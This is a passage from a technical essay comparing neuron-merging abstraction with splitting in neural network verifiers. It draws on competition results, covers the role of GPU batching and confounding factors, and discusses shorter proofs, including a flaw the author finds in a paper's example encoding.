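The competition results suggest that splitting can succeed without GPUs. All the teams used CPUs in 2020, and by 2022 the top three used GPUs. But in 2024 the tools in second to fifth place (PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and NNV) all ran without a GPU. PyRAT switched to a GPU between 2025 and 2026, and its share of the maximum score in the main track went from 77% to 76%, though this comparison is rough because the benchmarks also changed. GPU batching helps to explain why α,β-CROWN leads other splitting tools, but it explains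 the absence of merging less well, because splitting tools without a GPU also did well.

### How many neurons merge cheaply

The ACAS Xu results suggest that trained networks often contain few neurons that can merge with little error, which weakens the case for merging. When CEGAR-NN started from full merging, its final networks were on average only 13% smaller than the originals, although they were much smaller on robustness queries that left a wide margin for error. The number of neurons that can stay merged therefore depends on the property as well as the network.

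Some merges that lose little precision also bring little benefit. In the CORA example, two of the three deleted neurons always output 0. Bound propagation shows this before the neurons are deleted, and a splitting verifier treats such neurons exactly without splitting. The third has a range of 0.02, so relaxing it would add very little error.

Networks that encode logical formulas show how badly merging can go when neurons do different jobs. In the encoding from the first section, a clause with three literals contributes

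1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

Suppose a second clause uses x₄, x₅ and x₆. To over-approximate the output, the method takes the smaller weight on each connection and adds the outgoing weights, which gives

2 − 2·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − x₅ − x₆)

For inputs of 0 and 1, merging two clauses this way counts both as satisfied if any of their six literals is true. Merging more clauses makes the condition even weaker. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode formulas in a similar way, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Trained networks are probably more redundant than these, but the merging papers mostly report the size of the final network, not how many of its neurons were near-duplicates.

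Another 2026 benchmark would be a good test for merging because its networks are known to have simpler equivalents. Its designers used Relusplitter to turn existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. No entrant describes a method for recovering the simpler networks.

### Confounding factors

The history isn't a controlled comparison of merging and splitting. Researchers tested merging mostly with Marabou and Planet, on small networks and without a GPU, while splitting verifiers received years of development. α,β-CROWN, for example, combines improvements from at least seven papers. In 2025 its team added a method that discards parts of subproblems and tightens neuron bounds, which they say reduced the problem size and running time by more than half each on one control problem.

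Engineering effort may now be a smaller obstacle. The Vibecheck team built their tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. But the team could draw on years of published work on splitting, and anyone building a merging tool would have less to draw on.

Some experiments run the same verifier with and without merging. In the older ones, CEGAR-NN and NARv helped Marabou and Planet solve many more hard problems. In the 2025 tests of ARVerifier, merging never cut running time by as much as a fifth.

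ARVerifier saved about the same proportion with Marabou as with α,β-CROWN, so the difference between the older and newer results may come from the problems or the merging method rather than the verifier's speed. All these networks were also small by the competition's standards. No published experiment appears to add merging to a current GPU verifier on the competition's large convolutional networks, with the same hardware and time limits.

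Such an experiment could distinguish between the explanations. If merging reduced the time per subproblem but not the number of subproblems, its overlap with relaxation would probably explain its small benefit. If it reduced neither, the networks probably have too few neurons that can be merged without losing much precision. A large benefit would suggest that developers abandoned merging too early.

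### Using both methods together

A splitting verifier can check CORA's merged networks after only a small change. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* gives two ways to encode the networks' interval constants for Marabou. The first replaces each affected neuron's equation with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. The second adds an input variable that ranges over the interval and connects it directly to the neuron.

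A verifier could also merge neurons during the search. It could delete the same neurons in every subproblem and recompute only their intervals, so all the subproblems would keep the same network shape and a GPU could still process them together. As splits narrowed the neurons' ranges, the intervals would shrink, and the merge would become more precise in each branch. The verifier would have to keep any neuron it had split on, or at least its phase condition, to preserve the benefit of the split.

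Choosing different neurons to merge in each subproblem could be more precise, but the subproblems would then have different shapes and would be harder to process in a batch. This might be one reason the CORA team doesn't mention merging in its competition entries, which rely on batches, though the team doesn't discuss this explanation.

### Shorter proofs

Merging may be more useful for producing proofs than for speed. Verifiers contain bugs. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but it is much harder to check a claim that none exists. The organizers therefore hope to eventually require a proof that a separate program can verify.

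Marabou can already write such proofs. Each one is a tree that records the splits, so it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* (Elboher, Isac, Katz, Ladner and Wu) proposes to shorten these proofs by dividing each into two parts. The first shows that the merged network over-approximates the original, and the second shows that the merged network has the property. The first part is easy to check, because the checker only has to confirm which neurons were deleted and recompute their intervals layer by layer.

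Their algorithm first verifies merged networks without writing proofs, refining them after each spurious counterexample. Once a merged network passes, the algorithm produces the two-part proof for that network alone. Failed rounds still take time but don't make the proof longer, so repeated queries are less of a drawback here than when the goal is a quick answer.

The paper describes work in progress and includes no implementation or measurements, so it isn't yet known how much shorter the proofs would be. The authors expect them to be considerably shorter because the merged networks have fewer neurons.

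A checker that recomputed the merged intervals would reject the Marabou encoding in the paper's own example. The merging rule gives the output neuron's constant the interval [−0.55, −0.45], but the encoding uses [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper gives elsewhere as the range of the output. When all four inputs are 1, the real network outputs 0.2. The two neurons that remain after merging contribute 0.7, so the encoding allows only outputs between 0.65 and 1.15, which excludes the real one. The property forbids negative outputs, so this mistake could make an unsafe network look safe.
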